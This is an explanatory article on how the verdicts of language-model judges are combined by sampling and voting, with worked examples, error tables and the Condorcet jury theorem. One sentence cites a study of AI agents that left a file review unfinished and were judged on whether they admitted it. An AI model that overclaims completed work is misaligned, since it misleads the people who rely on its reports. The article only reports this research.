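# Repeated sampling and voting over the verdicts of language-model judges

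## Judges, verdicts and choosing among candidate answers

A language-model judge is a language model that takes a problem and a proposed answer and assesses whether the answer is correct, or how good it is. Much of the literature calls it a verifier. A verdict is the judge's conclusion in a single run. Judges are useful in problem solving because a model that gets a mathematics problem right only some of the time can attempt it many times, and a judge can then choose which attempt to submit. A judge's verdict on the same answer can also change from one run to the next, so one can run the judge several times and average the verdicts or take a vote.

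Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, gave the procedure its usual form. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems released with the paper. For every test problem, a version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions, a second model estimated the probability that each was correct, and the solution with the highest estimate was submitted. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Cobbe and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, even if the reasoning was faulty, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) follow the same convention in *Variation in Verification*.

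### One problem through the pipeline

Carol spends four hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. What percentage of her time went into editing? She spent 1.5 of the 7.5 total hours editing, so the answer is 20%.

The model that writes solutions is the generator, each solution is a candidate, and N is the number of candidates per problem. Suppose N is 4. The first candidate is a real example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). It adds up the 7.5 hours correctly, but then divides 90 by 7.5 without converting the minutes to hours, and gets 12%. The other three are invented for illustration. The second makes the same mistake and also gets 12%, the third leaves the editing out of the total and gets 25%, and the fourth gets 20%.

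Zhang and colleagues built their judge by fine-tuning a model from Google's Gemma family. For each candidate, the judge first writes a critique, which is a step-by-step check of the solution, and then a verdict. In the third step of its critique of the 12% candidate, it writes that the editing time should be in hours, which would give 20%, and its verdict is "No". A judge that writes a critique and then a verdict as ordinary text is a generative verifier. Some generative verifiers are trained for the purpose, as this one was, while others are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt.

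A yes or no verdict loses information, so Zhang and colleagues instead use the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes" at the point of the verdict. By default, the judge writes 32 critiques of each candidate, so k, the number of verdicts per candidate, is 32. The average probability of "Yes" for Carol's 12% was 0.25.

Under best-of-N, the system submits the candidate with the highest judge score. If the 20% candidate scores 0.9 and the 12% candidate scores 0.25, the system submits the 20% candidate, which is the right answer. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, which a system can break by picking at random among the accepted candidates.

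Another rule, self-consistency, uses no judge. It samples N candidates and submits the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The idea is that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. With 40 samples per problem, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. It fails on the four candidates for Carol's problem, because two give the answer with unconverted minutes and only one gives the right answer. It also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters; two correct computer programs are seldom identical. Self-consistency is the natural baseline because it needs no computation beyond generating the candidates,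 and a judge that can't beat it with the same total computation is not worth running.

### One answer alone or two side by side

Carol's problem uses pointwise judging, in which the judge sees one candidate at a time and gives it a verdict or a score. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates for the same problem and says which is better, with a tie sometimes allowed.

Pointwise scores bunch at the top, which is a problem for best-of-N. *$V_1$* (2026) gives the example of a programming task about assigning elements to groups by divisibility, with 16 candidate programs, four of them correct. The pointwise judge gave 10 out of 10 to twelve programs, nine of them wrong, and gave 3 to one of the correct programs. The program chosen from this twelve-way tie was wrong because its nested loop was too slow for the time limit. It gives the same output as the fast programs on small inputs,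 so inspecting it alone reveals no wrong output. Pairwise comparison put the slow and fast approaches side by side and ranked a correct program first.

This is one task, presented as an illustration, so it gives little evidence of how often the problem arises. Comparing every pair also takes more verdicts than pointwise judging, since 16 candidates make 120 pairs but need only 16 pointwise verdicts. Comparison introduces an error that pointwise judging does not have, a preference for whichever answer comes first. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

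### Why verdicts differ between runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token i it computes a number z_i, and turns these numbers into probabilities by the formula

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose that two tokens compete and their numbers differ by 1. At T = 1 the stronger token has a probability of 73%, and at T = 0.5 it has 88%. At T = 0, by convention, the model always takes the most probable token. At any higher temperature the choice is a draw, and whatever token comes up is part of the input for the next one. Small differences early in a critique can therefore grow. One critique of the 12% candidate may begin with the units and find the slip. Another may check that 90 divided by 7.5 is indeed 12, find the arithmetic sound, and end in "Yes".

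None of this happens in a discriminative verifier, which outputs a single score and writes no text. It computes the score from the problem and the candidate by a fixed calculation. Zhang and colleagues also ran such a verifier on Carol's 12%, and it gave that wrong answer a score of 0.84. Every further run would return 0.84 again, so averaging a hundred runs would change nothing. The same is true of a generative model that answers "Yes" or "No" directly, if one reads off the probability of "Yes" and no critique comes before it, because the variation that voting can use comes from sampling the critique.

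A generative judge at temperature 0 is nearly repeatable, but some of its verdicts still change between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0, mostly on comparisons of chatbot answers, and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The suspected causes are in the serving hardware, where rounding can depend on which other requests the machine processes in the same batch, but Ayyagari did not isolate them.

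At ordinary temperatures, judges vary widely in how often they repeat a verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a judge repeated its verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority for their question. The rate varied widely by question, with around a third never producing a dissenting verdict and a handful splitting almost evenly. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the 13.6% reflects both chance and the judges' preference for an answer's position.

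A stronger judge on a more clear-cut task can give much more consistent verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents that had left part of a file review undone admitted it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each of 774 such cases, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of them, so a single verdict would have given the same result in those cases. The amount of variation differs too much between these studies to give a general figure, and none of them concerns mathematics alone.

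### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can accept a wrong candidate or reject a correct one, and the two mistakes have different consequences. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured both on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with candidates from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and a pool of eight language-model judges, one of which is picked at random for each verdict. The rates were 93.1% and 50.7%. Applied to 100 correct and 100 wrong candidates, they give these counts:

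| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 93 | 51 |
| Rejected | 7 | 49 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The judges rarely reject a correct answer but accept half of the wrong ones. Of the 200 verdicts, 142 are right, an accuracy of 71%. But accuracy depends on the share of candidates that are correct. If 90% were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be 90% accurate. Zhou and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected. A judge that accepts everything scores 50% on this measure.

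The two rates depend on the problem and the generator as well as the judge. In experiments with 15 models, each serving as both generator and judge, Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept correct answers more reliably on easy problems, and that strong generators' errors are harder to detect than weak ones'. A rate measured on one generator's answers may therefore be badly wrong for another's.

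All of these figures describe single verdicts. Users care about the share of problems solved after the system has chosen one candidate, which can be lower or higher than verdict accuracy suggests. If a hard problem has one correct candidate among 100, a judge that is right 95% of the time on correct and wrong candidates alike will accept about five wrong ones, and a random pick among the accepted candidates is correct only about one time in five. A judge that gives every correct candidate a score of 0.40 and every wrong one 0.35 rejects them all at a threshold of 0.5, so its verdicts on correct candidates are all mistaken. Yet best-of-N with the same scores picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. Selection depends on the order of the scores within a problem, which verdict accuracy does not measure, so Zhang and colleagues report both verdict accuracy and the share of problems solved.

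Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct, so that there is a correct one to pick. (In work on programming it is called pass@k, where k is the number of candidates.) If each candidate is correct with probability p, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This formula applies to a single problem, and using an average p for many problems overestimates coverage when some problems are harder than others. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH collection 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage with ten candidates if all problems were equally hard. The actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested.

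With enough candidates, coverage can still go very high, but selection may not improve as much. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the number of candidates on the same kind of problems from 100 to 10,000. Coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the share of problems solved by majority vote or by a reward model (a discriminative scorer) rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. The models are old, but judging attracts so much attention because of this gap between having a correct answer and finding it.

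### Error that changes and error that repeats

Repeating a judge's verdict can correct random error, which varies between runs on the same input, but not systematic error, which recurs in every run. A candidate's acceptance propensity, q, is the probability that a fresh verdict on it is yes, and it helps distinguish the two kinds of error. A wrong candidate with q = 0.2 passes a single verdict one time in five but almost never passes a majority vote over many verdicts. If q = 0.8, the majority almost always accepts it, so a single verdict, which rejects it one time in five, gives better protection.

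The false acceptance rate is an average of q over wrong candidates, so it doesn't show whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. A rate of 50% could mean that every wrong candidate has q = 0.5, so each verdict is a coin toss. It could also mean that half of the wrong candidates have q = 1 and the other half have q = 0. In that case, every repeat returns the same verdict as the first, so k verdicts give no more information than one.

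Iyengar's data suggest that judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. Of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges had erred independently at the average rate. The judges were eight different models, so the mistakes come partly from how plausible the answers look rather than from one judge's quirks.

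Repeated sampling can make a judge's marks more consistent without correcting its bias. In a preregistered study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 school essays, each at least three times. One or two calls were enough to make a model's marks highly reproducible. Yet the models differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale for the same essays, and further calls only made each model more consistent at its own level of severity. The study used human marks as the reference because essays have no answer key, but the same reasoning applies to mathematics.

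Which errors repeat across runs depends partly on what stays constant. A judge that prefers the first of two answers makes the same mistake in every run if the order is fixed. If the order alternates, the judge favors each answer in turn, and the bias can cancel out in the average. Sampling new critiques does not correct an error that comes from the prompt, and neither method helps if the model lacks the knowledge to recognize what is wrong.

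Each candidate takes one run of the generator and k runs of the judge, and compute is limited. The choice between getting another verdict on the same candidate and generating another candidate depends on how much each would help. Another verdict will repeat part of the judge's error. Another candidate may be the first correct one, or it may be one more wrong answer that the judge accepts.

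## Combining several verdicts into one score

Suppose a judge has checked the same candidate k times. Let v_i be 1 if run i ended in "Yes" and 0 if it ended in "No", and let p_i be the probability of "Yes" in that run. There are four common ways to combine these numbers.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority | Accept if more than half of the v_i are 1 |
| Share of yes verdicts | (1/k) Σ v_i |
| Mean probability of "Yes" | (1/k) Σ p_i |
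| Unanimity | Accept only if every v_i is 1 |

Majority and unanimity are threshold rules, which accept a candidate if at least m of its k verdicts are yes. With three verdicts, m is 2 for a majority and 3 for unanimity. These rules suit a system that may decline to answer or send a solution back for revision, because it has to decide whether to accept a candidate. The share of yes verdicts and the mean probability are numbers, so a system can use them to rank candidates, as best-of-N requires.

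The rules can disagree about the same runs. Suppose that a judge writes three critiques of each of two candidates, with these invented probabilities of "Yes":

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Yes verdicts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Candidate B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 0.42 |

Two thirds of the verdicts on each candidate are yes, so both candidates pass a majority vote and fail a unanimity rule. Only the mean ranks A above B. Candidate B passes the majority vote even though its mean is below one half, because its two yes verdicts had low confidence and its no verdict had high confidence.

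The share of yes verdicts among k verdicts can take only k + 1 values. Three verdicts give four possible scores, so 16 candidates are certain to produce ties. Collecting more verdicts makes the scale finer. Averaging the model's probability of a yes verdict does too, but it requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

### A judge trained to write critiques

Averaging the probability of "Yes" over sampled critiques is the method of Zhang and colleagues, whose judge checked Carol's 12%. They score candidate y for problem x as

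score(x, y) = (1/k) Σ_i P("Yes" | x, y, c_i),

where c_1 to c_k are the critiques that the judge samples for that candidate. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and counts no votes. A critique can itself contain mistakes, such as objecting to a sound step, and the average depends less on any single critique as k grows.

Most of the work went into obtaining good critiques to train on. For grade-school problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote both the solutions and the critiques. Zhang and colleagues kept only the critiques whose verdict matched the known correctness of the solution. This filter alone would let through many bad critiques, because a guessed verdict has an even chance of being right. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote each critique, so that it could find faulty steps more easily. Any solution that reached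 the correct final answer could serve as the reference. They left the reference out of the training examples because the judge will not have one for new problems.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters to reproduce the critiques and the final "Yes" or "No" token by token. Adding examples of correct solutions to the training data made the models better judges, up to a point. Training on several critiques of the same solution also helped. The researchers suspect this keeps the model from learning the errors in any one critique.

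With k = 32, the 9-billion-parameter judge raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the generator. On 500 competition problems from MATH, the share rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates per problem, although the judge was trained only on grade-school mathematics. On the college mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the share rose from 47.6% to 56.1%, while a discriminative verifier reached 53.0%.

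The starting figures are for single solutions with no judge, so these gains combine the effects of having many candidates, writing critiques and averaging. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of critiques on GSM8K, the average overtook a single critique written at temperature 0 by the second verdict at all three model sizes. Even without averaging, one critique per candidate could be enough to beat the discriminative verifier on college mathematics.

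The trained judges also beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that was prompted to judge but not trained for it, and that wrote as many critiques. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the prompted judge's 32 verdicts were combined by majority vote, while each trained judge's were averaged.

A judge's scores can also weight a vote among final answers. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all candidates that reach the same answer and submits the answer with the largest total. In Carol's problem, if both 12% candidates score 0.25 and the 20% candidate scores 0.9, the totals are 0.5 for 12% and 0.9 for 20%, so the weighted vote chooses 20% where a plain vote would choose 12%. On MATH, weighted self-consistency needed 2.5 times as many candidates with the discriminative verifier as with the generative one to reach the same accuracy.

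These models are all old, and newer ones have largely solved GSM8K and MATH. Recent research on judges often uses written proofs instead, and general-purpose models can now write usable critiques when prompted. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, compared prompted judges with one they trained by reinforcement learning. They rewarded a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters whenever its verdict matched a human grader's, so they needed no example critiques.

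Mahdavi and colleagues tested the judge on 204 competition proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts on each. Training raised the judge's precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, from 23% to 54%. Its true acceptance rate, the share of correct proofs that it accepted, fell from almost 100% to 95%. On hard problems with numerical answers, precision rose only from 60% to 63%, while the true acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17%. The researchers suspect that the judge had mainly learned to object to missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better. A stricter prompt without any training gave similar results on the proofs, with a precision of 58% and a true acceptance rate of 87%.

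### Why a mean ranks candidates better than a vote

A yes-or-no decision discards information that the judge's mean score retains, as two wrong solutions from Zhang and colleagues show. The first calculates the saving from cancelling a cable subscription but overlooks that two streaming services cost $10 each. Its mean probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques was 0.0015. The second makes a mistake while simplifying the equation of a line, and its mean was 0.438. A cut-off at 0.5 rejects both, which hides the difference between a near-certain rejection and a close one. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate, so it could still submit the wrong equation if a correct candidate scored 0.43.

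Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this loss on a different task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. In their pointwise tests, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 9. They compared the usual practice of taking the most probable score with taking the mean of the distribution, Σ s · P(s), where P(s) is the probability that the model gives to score s. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the most probable score is 7 and the mean is 7.4. Across four judges, two test sets and several ways of asking, the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

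The mean score is more accurate than the most probable score almost entirely because of ties. On the test set RewardBench, GPT-4o without critiques was 84.0% accurate with the most probable score and 88.0% with the mean. The most probable scores were tied for 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those same pairs, the mean chose the preferred answer 72% of the time. That gain of 22 percentage points on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points overall, nearly the whole 4-point gap. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the same calculation shows that ties account for 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When GPT-4o was asked for a score out of 99, its most probable scores were still tied for 20% of pairs.

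Accuracy can also depend on whether a system combines a judge's runs before or after turning them into decisions. To counter a judge's preference for an answer's position, Wang and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. In one setting, Llama-3.1-8B was 73.1% accurate when they averaged the two runs' probabilities before deciding, but 56.7% accurate when they turned each run into a decision and then combined the decisions. When the runs contradict each other, the two decisions cancel out, but the averaged probabilities still show which preference was stronger.

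When Wang and colleagues scored answers with the mean, the judges did better without a written explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons, which seems to conflict with the case for critiques. Writing an explanation first narrowed the distribution of scores. GPT-4o's average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each judge wrote only one explanation, at temperature 0, and Wang and colleagues note that they did not test averaging over many. This matters because a critique that argues for a conclusion leaves little doubt in the verdict that follows, so the judge's uncertainty shows up mainly as disagreement between critiques. Their task also concerns preferences between answers, where step-by-step reasoning may help less than it does in mathematics.

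If critiques usually end in a firm verdict, most p_i are close to 0 or 1, and the mean probability is almost the same as the share of yes verdicts. The number of critiques then matters more than the token probabilities. In line with this, Mahdavi and colleagues averaged 32 verdicts per proof to choose the best of several proofs, and found that grading on a 7-point scale had no consistent advantage over yes-or-no verdicts. The average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts can already take 33 values.

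A mean gives low and high scores equal weight, but a judge may be more reliable when it gives a low score than when it gives a high one. Wang and colleagues tried subtracting a measure of how far the scores spread below their mean, which lowers the ranking of an answer with some chance of a very low score. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (Meshkov, 2026) uses an average with an adjustable weight on low scores, but it combines verdicts on the separate statements in one answer rather than verdicts from repeated runs.

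### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

Unanimity gives a single objection the power to reject. Suppose that a judge accepts a correct candidate with probability a = 0.9 and a wrong one with probability b = 0.3, and that its verdicts are independent. All three of its verdicts on a correct candidate are yes with probability a³ = 0.729. At least two are yes with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

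Replacing a with b in the same formulas gives false acceptance rates of 0.027 and 0.216. Precision also depends on the fraction of candidates that are correct.

| Rule | True acceptance | False acceptance | Precision if half are correct | Precision if one in ten is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.729 | 0.027 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
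| Unanimity of five | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.96 |

Majority voting lowers both error rates. Requiring three unanimous yes verdicts almost eliminates false acceptances but rejects 27% of correct candidates, and requiring five rejects 41%. Unanimity raises precision quickly because a correct candidate is three times as likely as a wrong one to get a yes (0.9 against 0.3), so each yes triples the odds that the candidate is correct. If half of the candidates are correct, the odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 27 to 1 after three yes verdicts. If one in ten is correct, they start at 1 to 9 and reach 3 to 1.

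How much it matters that correct candidates are rejected depends on how many the problem has. If it has four, requiring three unanimous verdicts rejects all of them only 0.5% of the time (0.271⁴), again assuming independence. If it has only one, that candidate is rejected 27% of the time. The system may then submit nothing, which is better than a wrong answer only in some uses.

The table also assumes that every wrong candidate has the same acceptance propensity of 0.3. In practice the judge misses some errors in every run. Requiring unanimity doesn't catch those either, but it does help with errors that the judge catches only occasionally. If a wrong candidate's acceptance propensity is 0.7, a majority vote of three accepts it with probability 0.784, and a unanimous vote of three with probability 0.343.

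### Rejecting a proof when any run finds an error

Strict rules for combining verdicts suit mathematical proofs because one broken step can invalidate the whole proof. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a collection of competition solutions with human annotations, counts a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake. A single run can easily miss an error in a long proof, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the proof is sound, while a run that points to a specific false step is much stronger evidence against it.

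*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) uses repeated checks to decide whether to accept proofs for the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A model writes a proof and tries to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. An optional review removes false complaints from the list. The model then revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks.

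With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems. In a separate evaluation, the same models had scored between 21% and 38% when each wrote 32 solutions and selected the most promising one. The comparison supports the whole procedure, including the revisions, but doesn't show how much the five checks contributed. Huang and Yang say that their judge seldom misses critical errors, and that a few more runs would probably catch any it did miss. They base this on experience and give no error rates. They also ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which probably made the five checks more alike than a higher temperature would have.

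A proof that fails a check is revised and checked again, so a correct proof can still succeed after a failure, but a wrong proof also gets more chances to pass. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives the settings from a later test of the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each run allowed up to 30 rounds of checking and revision and stopped after ten failures in a row. Each problem had up to 100 parallel runs, and on two problems none of them returned a solution. Suppose a wrong proof never changes and passes each check with probability 0.3. Its chance of passing the first five checks is only 0.2%, but its chance of passing five in a row at some point in 30 checks is about 4%.

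Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared strict rules with a majority vote in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their simplest method runs the judge several times on the whole proof and rejects the proof if any run finds an error, so acceptance must be unanimous. They tested this method and the majority vote on 300 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, counting a solution as correct only if human graders had given it full marks. As the number of verdicts grew, the strict rule improved steadily, while the majority vote hardly improved. They explain that a run that finds the error is often in the minority, as in the example with an acceptance propensity of 0.7, so a majority vote discards the most useful verdict.

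Mahdavi and colleagues found the same limit with a stronger judge. They asked GPT-5 to check 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor showing the judge a correct solution fixed this.

Reading the whole proof repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues also developed a progressive method. The judge first checks the whole proof. If it finds no error, it checks each half separately, then each quarter, with the full proof still in view. It stops after any round that finds an error, so obviously wrong proofs need few checks. Three rounds require at most seven checks.

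On the full set of 1,000 solutions, the progressive method lowered GPT-5-mini's true acceptance rate from 91.7% for a single check to 85.0%, and its false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18.4%. The 34% follows from the combined score that Huang and colleagues report. Out of 100 correct and 100 wrong proofs, the method would reject about seven more correct proofs and about 16 more wrong ones than a single check.

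This table also lists the tokens used per proof, with input tokens counted at a reduced weight. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected.

| Judge | Method | Score | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | 7,147 |
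| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.77 | 40,667 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Progressive, three rounds | 0.79 | 11,680 |

For GPT-5-mini, twelve full checks scored slightly higher than the progressive method but used five times as many tokens. The weaker Qwen model gained more from either method.

Huang and colleagues also used the rules to solve problems, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview writing and revising proofs until the judge accepted them. On the 2025 IMO, the model's first proofs earned 13 of 42 points. Revising until a proof passed twelve full checks earned 17 points, and the progressive method earned 22 while using a quarter fewer tokens. These totals come from only six problems, and on one of them both methods scored lower than the first proof.

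### How many correct proofs a strict rule rejects

Some of the proofs that human graders marked as correct may be wrong, so a judge that rejects one is not necessarily mistaken. Huang and colleagues read a sample of the rejected proofs and sorted the judges' objections into three groups.

| Judge | Critical error | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
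| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

On this evidence, a strict rule rejects few correct proofs when the judge is strong, and most of the weak judge's objections are wrong. But the samples contain only 10 or 20 proofs per judge. Huang and colleagues also looked only at rejections, where a grading mistake makes the judge look worse than it is. They did not look for wrong proofs that both the graders and the judge had accepted.

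The definition of an error also matters. Huang and colleagues told the judge to pass a proof with small, easily repaired slips and to reject it only for a critical error. Without such an instruction, each additional check is another chance to reject a sound proof over something trivial. Mahdavi and colleagues got worse results from a similar idea. They had a model divide each proof into steps, judged every step separately and accepted the proof only if all steps passed. Precision rose, but the judge rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell. Even if a judge accepts each sound step 98% of the time, and independently, it passes a sound 20-step proof only 67% of the time.

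Requiring more than a majority but less than unanimity to accept an item can catch more bad items while still accepting most good ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written about faulty student programs. The judges approved almost everything, and a majority vote accepted 81% of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced this to 69%, while still accepting 95.5% of the good feedback. The threshold of four came from comparing the results with human labels, so a new task would need its own labelled examples.

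Jain and colleagues also found that about 10% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. A missing verdict works like a no when a candidate needs a fixed number of yes verdicts, and like a yes when rejection needs a fixed number of objections. They used the verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was good. With a majority vote, the largest error in these estimates was 14.8 percentage points, and it fell to 4.8 after they repaired most of the missing verdicts. The repairs made little difference to the rule based on four objections.

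## How accuracy changes as votes are added

The classical argument for majority decisions is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when every verdict on a yes-or-no question has the same probability r of being right and the verdicts err independently. If r is above one half, a majority of several verdicts is right more often than a single verdict, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of verdicts grows. If r is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single verdict, and its accuracy approaches zero.

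For an odd number of verdicts k, the majority is right with probability

M_k(r) = Σ_{j > k/2} C(k, j) r^j (1 − r)^(k − j),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k verdicts are right. For three verdicts this is M_3(r) = r³ + 3r²(1 − r), which gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784 if r = 0.7. Five verdicts give 0.837 and nine give 0.901. Each further verdict adds less: the first two extra verdicts add 8.4 percentage points, the next two add 5.3, and the four after that add 6.4 between them.

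Adding one verdict to an odd number of verdicts does not improve accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. With two verdicts, the decision is right with probability r² + ½ · 2r(1 − r), which equals r, the accuracy of one verdict. Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that the same holds for every even number of verdicts, so four verdicts are no more accurate than three.

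### When some items are harder than others

A fresh verdict on a candidate has some chance r of being right. Condorcet's assumption that r is the same for every item (here, every candidate) rarely holds for a judge. r equals the acceptance propensity q if the candidate is correct and 1 − q if it is wrong, because the right verdict on a wrong candidate is no.

If half the items have r = 0.95 and the other half have r = 0.45, a single verdict is still right 70% of the time on average, but the curve is quite different.

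| Verdicts | Every item at 0.70 | Items at 0.95 | Items at 0.45 | Half at 0.95, half at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.993 | 0.425 | 0.709 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.999 | 0.407 | 0.703 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.379 | 0.689 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the mixed population of easy and hard items, a majority vote over three verdicts is slightly more accurate than a single verdict, but a vote over nine is less accurate than one. Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the judge's most frequent verdict on each item, so accuracy rises on items the judge usually gets right and falls on those it usually gets wrong. In the limit, the majority gets every easy item right and every hard item wrong.

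Going from one verdict to three changes the accuracy on each item by r(1 − r)(2r − 1), which is a gain of 4.3 points on the easy items (r = 0.95) and a loss of 2.5 points on the hard ones (r = 0.45). Averaged over the two halves, accuracy rises by 0.9 points. After three verdicts, the easy items have less than one point left to gain, while the hard items can still lose 42.5. The hard items lose accuracy slowly because their r is close to one half, so it takes many verdicts before the majority is almost always wrong.

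An improvement at three verdicts is therefore not evidence that nine would be better still. Under the formula, the gain from going from one verdict to three is largest at r = 0.79, where it is 9.6 points, so accuracy cannot rise by more than that on any mix of items.

Researchers had noticed this rise and fall before they applied the finding to judges. Iyengar credits Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, in *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), with showing that the accuracy of voting may not keep rising as calls are added, and that how it changes depends on the mix of easy and hard questions.

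### Bounding the curve with two verdicts per item

A judge that is right 70% of the time could follow either of these curves, or many others. Telling them apart directly requires estimating r for every item, which takes many verdicts on each. Liu shows that two verdicts per item are enough to bound the whole curve if the right answers are known for a sample of items.

Suppose each item is judged twice, μ is the share of single verdicts that are right, and ν is the share of items on which both verdicts are right. If a single verdict on an item is right with probability r, both are right with probability r², so μ estimates the average of r and ν estimates the average of r². The accuracy of a majority vote over three verdicts is the average of M_3(r) = 3r² − 2r³, which is estimated by 3ν minus twice the average of r³. Only the average of r³ is unknown, and μ and ν restrict it to a narrow range.

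To see why, take any number a. The product r(r − a)² is never negative, so its average isn't either:

(average of r³) − 2aν + a²μ ≥ 0.

Setting a = ν/μ shows that the average of r³ is at least ν²/μ. A similar argument with (1 − r)(r − b)² gives a maximum. Together they put the accuracy of three verdicts between

ν + 2(μ − ν)²/(1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν²/μ.

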